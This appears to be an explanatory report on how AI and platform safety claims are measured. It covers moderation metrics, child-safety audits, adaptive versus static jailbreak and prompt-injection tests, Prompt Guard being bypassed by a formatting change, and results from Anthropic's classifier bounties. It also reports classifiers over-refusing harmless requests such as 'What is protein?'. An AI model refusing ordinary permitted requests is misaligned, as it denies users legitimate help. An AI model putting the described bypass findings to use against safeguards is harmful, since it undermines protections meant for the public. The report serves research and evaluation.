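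Restricting access to a detector protects the watermark but makes the company's claims harder to test. A company that limits its detector to experts can reduce this problem by publishing its error rates for different text lengths, languages and amounts of editing, and by letting independent researchers publish their own. A university might get access while an accused student could not, as with OpenAI's textGrain detector. The EU code requires detectors to provide a digitally signed record of a result on request, which could at least let the student show exactly what the university had tested.

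Someone who doesn't know which AI system wrote a text also doesn't know which detector to use, since each company's detector detects only that company's mark. Puccetti proposes a central service that would check a text's metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating company's detector. Users would not have to try the detectors one by one, but false positives would become more common. If 20 detectors each had a false positive rate of 1% and made independent errors, about 18% of human-written texts would trigger at least one. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each company would have to lower its detector's rate to about 0.05%, and the detector would then miss more watermarked texts.

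## How can a moderation system report high success while harmful posts stay up?

In 2021, Facebook reported that of the hate speech it removed, its software had found over 97% before any user complained. The same year, some of its employees estimated that its systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. Both figures could be right, because the first leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed.

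### A percentage of the posts removed

The 97% is the proactive rate. Facebook's head of integrity, Rosen (2021), defines it in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021* as the share of the content Facebook acted on that it had found before a user reported it. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 50, of which its software found 48 before a user reported them. The proactive rate is 48/50, or 96%, but 950 of the 1,000 posts are still up. The rate would be the same however many posts the platform missed, because the calculation includes only the posts it acted on.

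The rate can also rise without any improvement in the software. If the platform had removed another 10 posts because users reported them, the total would have been 60 and the proactive rate 80%. It could get back to 96% by ignoring those reports. *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, a Fox Business summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation of leaked documents, describes a similar effect. Around 2019, Facebook cut the time its reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made its AI look more successful in the company's public statistics.

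Meta's proactive rate is the share of the posts it acted on that its software found before users reported them. In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (2022), the rate for bullying on Facebook rose from 67% to 76.8% in one quarter, and Meta credited improvements in its AI. But the number of posts it acted on fell from 9.5 million to 8.2 million. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.4 million posts found by the software in the first quarter and 6.3 million in the second, while the posts that users reported first fell from about 3.1 million to 1.9 million. The rate rose because Meta acted on fewer user-reported posts. The software could still have improved, since there may have been slightly less bullying to find, but the higher rate is not evidence of improvement.

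### What the employees estimated

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% when it first published the figure. The trade publication AdExchanger reported a rate of 95% for the third quarter of 2020. That year, Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found, according to a Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). This is a different measure, the share of detected posts that Facebook removed, but a listener could easily have taken it to mean 94% of all hate speech.

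The internal estimates became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former employee who had copied tens of thousands of pages of company research. CBS News' *Whistleblower* quotes one document from that year: "we may action as little as 3-5% of hate". The estimate for violence and incitement was about 0.6%. In a 2019 note, a senior engineer estimated the figure for hate speech at 2% and doubted that Facebook could get beyond 10–20% soon without a major change in strategy.

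News reports often shortened these estimates to the share of hate speech removed. According to Fox Business, the hate-speech estimates counted views, so a post that a million people saw counted far more than one that ten people saw. They also covered only removals by automated systems. Leaving out other removals probably matters little, because if software found 97% of what Facebook removed, the rest would barely change the total. We still can't tell from the documents what share of hateful *posts* stayed up.

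### Facebook's reply

Facebook said the leaked figures showed too little of its work. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) explains that the company sets a high threshold for automatic removal to avoid deleting posts that condemn hate speech or describe experiences of it. When its classifiers are less certain, Facebook may show a post to fewer people, stop recommending the group or page it came from, or send it to human reviewers. A removal rate does not count the views these measures prevent.

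Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that people should judge Facebook by prevalence, the share of all views that show hate speech. AdExchanger quotes him already calling prevalence the most important metric in 2020, before the leak.

Facebook measures the prevalence of hate speech by sampling content that people have viewed, including posts that its software missed, and having reviewers label how much of it breaks the rules (Kantor, 2020, *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*). The first published figure was 0.10–0.11% of views, or 10 to 11 in every 10,000 (Rosen, 2020, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*). Prevalence was about 0.05% by October 2021 and 0.02% in the second quarter of 2022.

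### Does prevalence show that moderation works?

Prevalence is a much better guide than the proactive rate to how much hate speech people see. It is a poor guide to how much of it the platform stops, because it also depends on how much hate speech people post. In symbols,

prevalence = *H* × (1 − *s*) / *V*

Here *H* is the number of views hateful posts would get without moderation, *s* is the share of those views that moderation prevents, and *V* is the number of views of all content. If hateful posts would otherwise get 1% of all views and moderation prevents 95% of them, prevalence is 0.05%. Prevalence is also 0.05% if hateful posts would otherwise get 0.053% of all views and moderation prevents 5% of them. Low prevalence may therefore mean only that most people post about other things.

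The downward trend is better evidence for Facebook. If people kept trying to spread about the same amount of hate speech, a fall from 0.10% to 0.02% means that four fifths of the views that used to get through no longer did. But hateful posting may rise and fall with events. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Third Quarter 2021*, Rosen (2021) credits the decline partly to better technology and partly to changes in the News Feed, so the trend doesn't show how much the classifiers contributed.

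An average can also hide heavy exposure among some users. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, used Facebook's first prevalence figure to calculate that people could be seeing hate speech up to 10 billion times a week (Fortune, 2020). The ADL added that algorithms can increase exposure for people who already look for such content. Facebook answered that nobody should use the metric to make assumptions about the average user's experience. That is fair, but it also limits what Facebook can claim from the metric. If all users view the same number of posts and 1% of users see all the hate speech, a prevalence of 0.10% means that one in ten posts those users see is hateful.

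The prevalence figure also depends on how accurately reviewers label posts and how Meta defines hate speech. If true prevalence were 0.05%, reviewers who wrongly labelled one in 2,000 harmless views as hateful would roughly double the estimate. If Meta narrowed its definition, measured prevalence would fall even if people saw the same posts.

Meta paid the accounting firm EY to audit its figures for the last quarter of 2021. In the report published by Meta (2022), EY concluded that the figures were fairly stated according to the specified criteria. The audit supports the arithmetic and record-keeping, but it doesn't show that the criteria were the right ones. The five metrics it covered also did not include the share of violating content that Meta removed.

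Meta has since added a measure of wrongful enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which implies that roughly one in eleven or twelve actions was a mistake. Like the proactive rate, precision is a percentage of the content Meta acted on, so it doesn't count harmful posts that Meta missed.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of | Reported figure |
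|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive rate, hate speech | Posts found before a user report | Posts removed | over 97% (2021) |
| Internal estimate, hate speech | Views from posts that automated systems removed | Views of hate speech | 3–5% (2021) |
| Prevalence, hate speech | Views that show hate speech | All views | about 0.05% (2021) |
| Enforcement precision, all rules | Correct actions | All actions | about 91% on Facebook (2026) |

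### Testing Instagram's safety features

Outsiders can test Instagram's protections for teenagers more easily, because anyone can open an account and see whether a feature works. In September 2024 Meta announced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and restrict messages and sensitive content. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety executive, then tested Instagram's announced protections with researchers from New York University and Northeastern University. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) presents the results.

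The testers started from 53 entries on Meta's list of safety tools and tested 47. They set up accounts for teenagers, parents and adult strangers, then tried each feature in ordinary use and with a teenager or an outsider trying to get around it.

| Rating | Meaning | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Yellow | Worked, but with a notable limitation | 9 | 19% |
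| Green | Worked as described | 8 | 17% |

A feature counted as ineffective if someone could get around it in under three minutes. Nine of the features rated red never activated and appeared to have been discontinued. According to the report, another 20 were easy to evade, which leaves one red rating unexplained. Meta's list, which Fairplay describes as a collection of press releases, did not mark discontinued tools, so a parent could easily have mistaken it for a list of current protections.

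Horwitz reported that Reuters' own tests confirmed some of the findings. The researchers also found that Instagram's anti-bullying filters did not react to the phrases Meta had used to promote them. Internal documents showed that safety staff had warned that Meta was failing to maintain its automated detection of content about eating disorders and self-harm. A night-time mode that silences notifications did work, as did the requirement for parents to approve changes to a child's settings. Meta also appears to have fixed a serious fault that the testers found in March 2025, which let adults message teenagers who did not follow them.

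Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the report misrepresented how the tools worked. He said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Horwitz's article includes no figures from Meta for these improvements, but they could be real even if every rating in the audit is correct. Suppose one default setting prevents 900 of 1,000 unwanted contacts and nine other tools prevent none. Then 90% of the tools would fail an audit even though 90% of the unwanted contacts were prevented.

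The audit has its own denominator problem because it counts every tool equally, whether the tool reminds teenagers to take a break or blocks messages from strangers. Fairplay acknowledges that the tests did not measure how often teenagers encounter harm. In some cases, the rubric also demanded more than Meta had promised. A working tool could get a yellow rating because it was off by default or reduced harm without preventing it. But this stricter standard doesn't explain the 30 red ratings.

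### A wider test in 2026

In June 2026, researchers from the same two universities published tests of 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, a feature passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. Fifty-one features failed, including 20 of the 29 on Instagram (69%). This doesn't show that Instagram had got worse since 2025, because the researchers tested a different number of features by different criteria.

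Of the 51 failed features in Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*, nine were missing, 34 were broken and eight were only "buried", meaning too hard to find or set up. If the buried ones had counted as working, the failure rate would have been 50% instead of 59%. The article's platform totals add up to only 50 failures. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* says every platform failed at least half its tests, so the missing failure may belong to YouTube, which the university lists as failing 10 of 22 tests.

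The companies disputed the findings. Snap said that researchers trying to bypass safeguards were not typical users. That objection is reasonable for some of the tests, but it doesn't apply to TikTok suggesting harmful searches to a teen account. TikTok said an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended. According to Politis' *Social Media Child Safety Tools Often Fail to Deliver, Study Finds*, several companies argued that the tests might not have triggered some of the "missing" features, which outsiders can't rule out without knowing what should trigger them.

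The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that the Times replicated many of the findings. Lexie Matsumoto, one of the researchers, also pointed to phrases in the companies' statements such as "We make it difficult", which give testers nothing definite to check.

The measures that worked were mostly simple. Instagram made new teen accounts private automatically, and TikTok's version for children under 13 did not let them comment or send messages. Neither feature needs a classifier to recognise harmful content.

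### What the courts decided

Two New Mexico juries considered Meta's safety statements in 2026. In March, jurors in the first case, which was about child safety, ordered $375 million in penalties. PBS reports that they considered whether specific statements by Zuckerberg and other executives had misled users. In August a judge added $567 million and ordered new safeguards, including a monthly time limit for minors (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). The order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the safeguards. Meta said it would appeal.

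The second case concerned older claims about Facebook. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 25 September a jury found 26 of 29 public statements wilfully deceptive. Nine were about the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, and the case also covered Facebook's policies on hate speech, violence and misinformation. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The verdict is strong evidence that the company's public statements could mislead people, but the jury did not measure how much hate speech Facebook removed.

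### What an outsider would need

To check a removal rate, outsiders need an estimate of all the harmful content, including what the platform missed, and reporting posts doesn't provide one. In early 2026 ADL researchers reported 253 posts to Instagram, which removed 7% of them, according to a commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Because the ADL chose the posts, the result shows how Instagram handled those reports but not what share of all harmful posts it removes.

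A better test would start with a random sample of everything users upload, including posts that software blocks before anyone sees them. Independent reviewers would label the sample, then check later which harmful posts the platform had removed. If it had removed 8 of 200 harmful posts, the removal rate would be about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. If only one upload in 2,000 were harmful, the reviewers would have to label about 400,000 posts to find 200 harmful ones. Only the platform can supply such a sample. Google has also decided to close Perspective API, a free classifier for abusive comments that could have helped narrow the search.

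Outsiders also need to know how often users encounter harm, with separate figures for groups such as teenagers and for the most exposed users. Fairplay suggests large surveys, including one that Meta has already developed, and asks the company to publish the questions, methods and anonymised data. Surveys can capture unwanted contact that breaks no content rule, which prevalence figures omit.

A company could keep a dated public list of every safety feature it launches, changes or removes, with the conditions that should trigger each feature and the share of teenagers who have it switched on. Testers could then tell a discontinued tool from a broken one, and parents would know which announced protections still exist.

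## Why do filters that look strong in their makers' tests often fail in others'?

Makers usually run static tests, with attacks collected in advance, while outsiders often run adaptive ones, in which attackers adjust their methods to the defence. A defence may therefore stop 99% of attacks in its maker's test and almost none in someone else's. A filter that experts can beat may still stop casual users and delay a serious attacker by hours, but that is weaker protection than stopping 99% of attacks.

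### What image classifiers taught

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. Changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Many teams published defences that seemed to prevent this, but other researchers regularly broke them, often with variants of simple attacks that were already well known.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them made the standard attack programs fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each design, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

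Defences need adaptive tests, and cryptographers have followed a similar rule since the nineteenth century. According to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) in *The Attacker Moves Second*, most developers of chatbot defences overlooked this need, and adaptive testing of these defences was worse than it had been for image classifiers ten years earlier.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

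| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra instructions keep the model to its task or tell it to refuse harmful requests | 95% or more against all three |
| Training (3) | Developers train the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% against one, 100% against two |
| Filters (4) | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Over 90% against three, 71% against one |
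| Hidden checks (2) | The system runs a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 76% to 95% against one; the other failed in every case |

The clearest comparison comes from two of the prompting defences, which Nasr and colleagues tested against both static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Since the defences and the benchmark were the same, the difference came from the attacks.

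The attackers succeeded mostly through persistence rather than knowledge of the design. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an automated attack with no explicit knowledge of it, and 95% of the time against one with full knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The static attacks succeeded in none of the contest's scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants' collective success doesn't show that the defences were easy to beat. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of beating a defence, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A filter that stops almost everyone can still be a problem for its maker, because the one person who succeeds can tell the others.

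### Meta's Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024 with its Llama 3.1 models. Developers could put this small, free classifier in front of a chatbot to catch jailbreaks and prompt injections. Meta reported that it caught 97.5% of test jailbreaks from outside its training data, but warned that it was not immune to adaptive attacks.

Within about a week, the security company Robust Intelligence reported that a trivial change to a prompt's formatting could hide an attack from the classifier, raising the success rate of attacks from under 3% to nearly 100%. Meta's figure could still have been accurate for its own test set, which evidently contained few prompts formatted that way.

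In 2025 Meta released a second version of Prompt Guard, with changes meant to resist this sort of manipulation. Nasr and colleagues apparently tested that version, since they cite Meta's 2025 paper for it, and still got past it more than 90% of the time. They had the same success rate against Model Armor, a commercial filter from Google. Fixing a reported weakness is worthwhile, but it doesn't show how many others remain.

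### Why makers' figures come out so well

Many developers test against published collections of old attacks, and some also train their defences on similar examples. A high score may mean only that the defence recognises those examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

When developers test a filter with an attack program that searches for new prompts, they often use an existing program, run it with little computation and do not adapt it to the defence. Part of the reason is how much computation these searches can require. One widely used program sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text. A test with fewer queries is more likely to end before the program finds a prompt that works.

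A defence's designers are often best placed to find its weaknesses, but they have little reason to keep looking once the results are good. Their scoring can also be unreliable, because they often have another AI model judge whether an answer was harmful, and that model can make mistakes or be fooled. Nasr and colleagues checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Publication probably favours weak tests too. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence that a determined attacker could beat. Fifty test it thoroughly, find the weakness and publish nothing. The other fifty test it lightly and publish near-zero attack success rates. Those rates would be accurate for the tests that were run, but would mislead anyone who took them as a measure of security. This is an argument about incentives, not a measured effect, but companies have similar incentives when they choose which results to advertise.

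Makers also decide what counts as a harmful request. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, a published account of the model's safety tests, that the model responded safely to 99.8% of OpenAI's most severe biology prompts and 97.0% of prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Both results could be accurate, because the two tests used different prompts and an answer can be safe without being a refusal. But a buyer who saw only OpenAI's numbers would expect far fewer requests to get through than SecureBio found.

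### What a beatable filter is still worth

The strong attacks in these studies are not typical of everyday misuse. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had large amounts of computing power, and when testing filters, they let the automated attack see the classifier's confidence score. They were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They also wrote that filters are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks. A result of "over 90%" is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter stops a casual user who tries a few prompts from a forum.

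A filter can also make misuse more expensive. If each attempt costs an attacker *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of the first success is

*c* / *p*

A filter that lowers *p* from 50% to 0.5% will still fail eventually, but attackers will need a hundred times as many attempts on average. This assumes that they learn nothing from their failures, so a skilled attacker would need fewer. Real attackers, however, may lose their accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card describes reviewing accounts for repeated dangerous requests and suspending or banning the worst offenders. Nasr and colleagues tested the defences, not this enforcement.

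Making attacks harder helps more against some harms than others. OpenAI argues that a single dangerous answer about biology is less worrying because an attacker would probably need help with many steps. This is a good argument for filters that stop most jailbreaks, but it is weaker if a universal jailbreak lets the attacker keep getting help. It is also weaker for prompt injection, where one success may be enough to leak someone's private data, and an attacker can try the same trick on thousands of people.

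### Forty times longer

The best evidence that filters have become harder to beat comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures a safeguard's strength by how long AISI's experts take to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested, but in two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on models released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

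AISI credits such progress to extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly. More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from a public contest, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called the progress on safeguards "huge strides" but acknowledged that every system was still vulnerable. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (testers who act as attackers), is more cautious in *State of Jailbreaks*, calling time-to-break "a pretty rough metric" and giving other times that show how uneven the progress was.

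| What AISI's experts tried to break | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Biology safeguards, earlier model | 10 minutes |
| Biology safeguards, model released six months later | over 7 hours |
| One model's biology safeguards | 5 hours |
| The same model's safeguards against other harms | 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes to 5 hours |

A company could truthfully advertise the five-hour figure for a model that experts could jailbreak in 10 minutes on another subject. The fortyfold rise also comes from comparing two different tasks. The testers used a public weakness on the earlier model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. If someone had published that new jailbreak, the next person might have been able to get past the later model in minutes, until the company fixed the weakness.

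Chance could explain some of the difference, because the comparison uses only one search per model. If finding a jailbreak were pure luck, with the same chance of success every minute, the times for two equally strong safeguards would still differ by a factor of at least 39 in 5% of comparisons. Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the result would only just pass the usual test for statistical significance. Experts don't search purely by luck, so the evidence is stronger than this calculation implies, but repeated tests by several teams would make it much more convincing.

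The measure can also understate progress. Davies reports that AISI's attacks became more sophisticated as the defences improved, so the 2025 team might have broken an older model faster than the 2023 team did. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tests don't check whether a model's answers are accurate or usable by a novice. Someone who gets past a safeguard may therefore not gain a dangerous ability.

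### One model, three results

AISI had listed no second edition of the report by 25 November 2026, but some of its results from that year are public. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times article, reports that the red team got the newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The 2025 trend concerned biology, so this result can't extend it. The number of hours people need to find a jailbreak may also become a less informative measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

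GPT-5.6 offers a better comparison, because three organisations tested its safeguards in mid-2026.

| Tester | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated search using over 700,000 hours of GPU time | Its best jailbreak completed 10% of hacking tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| AISI | Repeated rounds of testing with inside information about the safeguards | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours |
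| FAR.AI | Automated combinations of known techniques | No universal jailbreak found below an estimated cost of $14,000 |

The first two results come from OpenAI's system card, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an outside result that makes its safeguards look weaker. OpenAI's 0% applies to one jailbreak that it already knew about and had just worked to block, so the test was effectively static by then. AISI kept looking for new jailbreaks between rounds of fixes and expected to find more. Its testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and the classifiers' verdicts. Without this information, which ordinary attackers don't have, they would probably have needed longer, but the system card doesn't include an estimate of how much.

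OpenAI wrote that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it wanted attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them in GPT-5.6. AISI's results are consistent with this claim but don't confirm it for outsiders.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, provides the third result. It measures in dollars what it costs to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models under the same conditions, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. Finding a jailbreak that worked across every area tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood every attack.

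A common test lets readers compare companies' safeguards, which the companies' own descriptions rarely allow. However, the prices are for a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, and the group held some attacks back. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Attackers can also share a jailbreak, so one that cost $14,000 to find would cost $14 per person if 1,000 people used it before the developer blocked it.

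OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. Astra's system card reports that previously known hacking jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits in one benchmark, but that new searches found other jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block.

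### How much time a filter can buy

AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. A filter only has to keep most attackers out during that period, so it can be useful even if some people break it.

A strong filter on a closed model can only delay wide access to a new hacking ability, because developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, eventually catch up. Users can cheaply remove much of the safety training from these models and switch off any filters around them. In 2026, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The delay may therefore last about half a year, provided that nobody publishes a working jailbreak in the meantime.

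## What did Anthropic claim for its classifiers, and what did outsiders find?

AISI credits Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, among other protections, with making leading models harder to jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic announced that testers had spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. People have since found universal jailbreaks for several other versions, usually after a lot of work, and Anthropic has published those results too. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a bypass of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic considered minor and the government considered a threat to national security.

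### How the classifiers are trained and placed

Anthropic announced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* on 3 February 2025. Developers start with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow. The rules might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model then writes many requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The developers have these translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a forbidden subject in unusual wording. They also add harmless requests from contractors to reduce false positives. When a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data.

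The 2025 system had one classifier before the model and another after it. The input classifier checks the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If *pₜ* is the estimate after *t* tokens and *θ* is the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first *t* for which

*pₜ* > *θ*

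A lower threshold stops harmful answers sooner, but a long harmless answer has many chances to cross it and be stopped by mistake. The system can't take back what the user has already read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming error that let testers see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced the result to this error.

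The classifiers provided much more protection than Claude's own safety training. On a sample of the testers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against Claude with safety training alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

### A prototype that refused too much

For the prototype test, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Over two months, 183 of them actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

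None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, although nine contained answers to more than six at that level. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000 hours" was a cautious description. They warn, however, that the estimate relies partly on testers' own reports and may be too high.

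The prototype's big weakness was that it refused too many harmless requests, as Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement. According to the paper, it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The prototype may have been hard to beat simply because it blocked so much, so this test could not show how well a usable filter would do.

Anthropic then built an updated version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The new version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, an increase that could have been chance. It needed 23.7% more computing power than Claude alone.

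The 4.4% figure comes from a static test that was demanding because it included attacks designed to get past classifiers. An attacker who picked prompts from the set at random would need about 23 attempts on average for one success, compared with just over one without the classifiers. No single technique in the set got answers to all ten questions, as a universal jailbreak would.

### The public demo

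From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic also invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by the classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had fed in parts of an answer and changed the technique for some questions.

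Three days after the demo ended, Anthropic added these results to the original post, with a dated change log, and later named the winners. The claim about the prototype and the later jailbreak therefore appear on the same page. Anthropic paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

Anthropic argued that the demo was easier to beat than a real product. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could update a real product after spotting an attack. Both points are fair, but participants had only a week, and Anthropic didn't offer prize money until the third day.

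The prototype seems to have done better than the demo version, but this is weak evidence that it was harder to break. Even if testers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average in both versions, they would find none in 3,000 hours about 44% of the time.

### What "none found" supports

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of *λ* per hour, and that every hour is equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in *T* hours is

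*e*^(−*λT*)

This chance falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. Finding none in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one per 330 hours. At that rate, 330 people who each spent an hour attacking the system would find one universal jailbreak on average.

The table applies this to four tests. The third is from Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The fourth is the bug bounty that Anthropic cited when it launched Fable 5.

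| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | Highest rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | over 3,000 | 0 | one per 1,000 hours |
| Public demo, 2025 | about 3,700 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Newest classifiers, January 2026 | about 1,736 | 0 | one per 580 hours |
| Fable 5 bug bounty, June 2026 | over 1,000 | 0 | one per 330 hours |

On this calculation, the demo rules out more than the unbroken Fable 5 test, even though someone broke the demo, because the demo lasted much longer. A test in which no break was found can therefore be weaker evidence than one in which a break was found, though it sounds better in an advertisement.

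The calculation assumes that the hours are comparable and independent, and they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found four universal jailbreaks for an older version of the classifiers, which took an average of 27 hours each by the testers' own account. A universal jailbreak for a later design took 100 hours. If success usually takes one person dozens of hours, 100 people who each give up after ten hours may find nothing, while ten people who each spend 100 hours may find several. Testers who try the same familiar tricks also repeat one another's failures, so 1,000 hours of testing may amount to far fewer independent hours.

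The attackers' skill matters at least as much. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for another of Anthropic's designs, but experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and substantial effort.

There is good evidence that the classifiers have become more practical. The newest version refused 0.05% of requests in a month of trials on real traffic. It also appears harder to beat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older version. A weakness counted as serious if a jailbreak got answers to more than five of the eight questions. The difference could still be luck. If the new version were as weak as the old one, testers would have found at most one such weakness about 12% of the time.

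### Fable 5's launch

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its first "Mythos-class" model only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because it was so good at hacking. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which remained restricted. Fable 5's classifiers pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

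At the launch, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also said that the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible. AISI's progress is arguably more informative than the bounty's failure to find one, since AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by its 2025 report. Still, Fable 5 withstood every attack in FAR.AI's comparison of four models.

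Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and said the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The classifiers could still block very ordinary questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* gives "What is protein?" as an example.

The margin also made the model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. (This was separate from the hidden limits on AI research that Fortune (2026) reported the day after the launch.)

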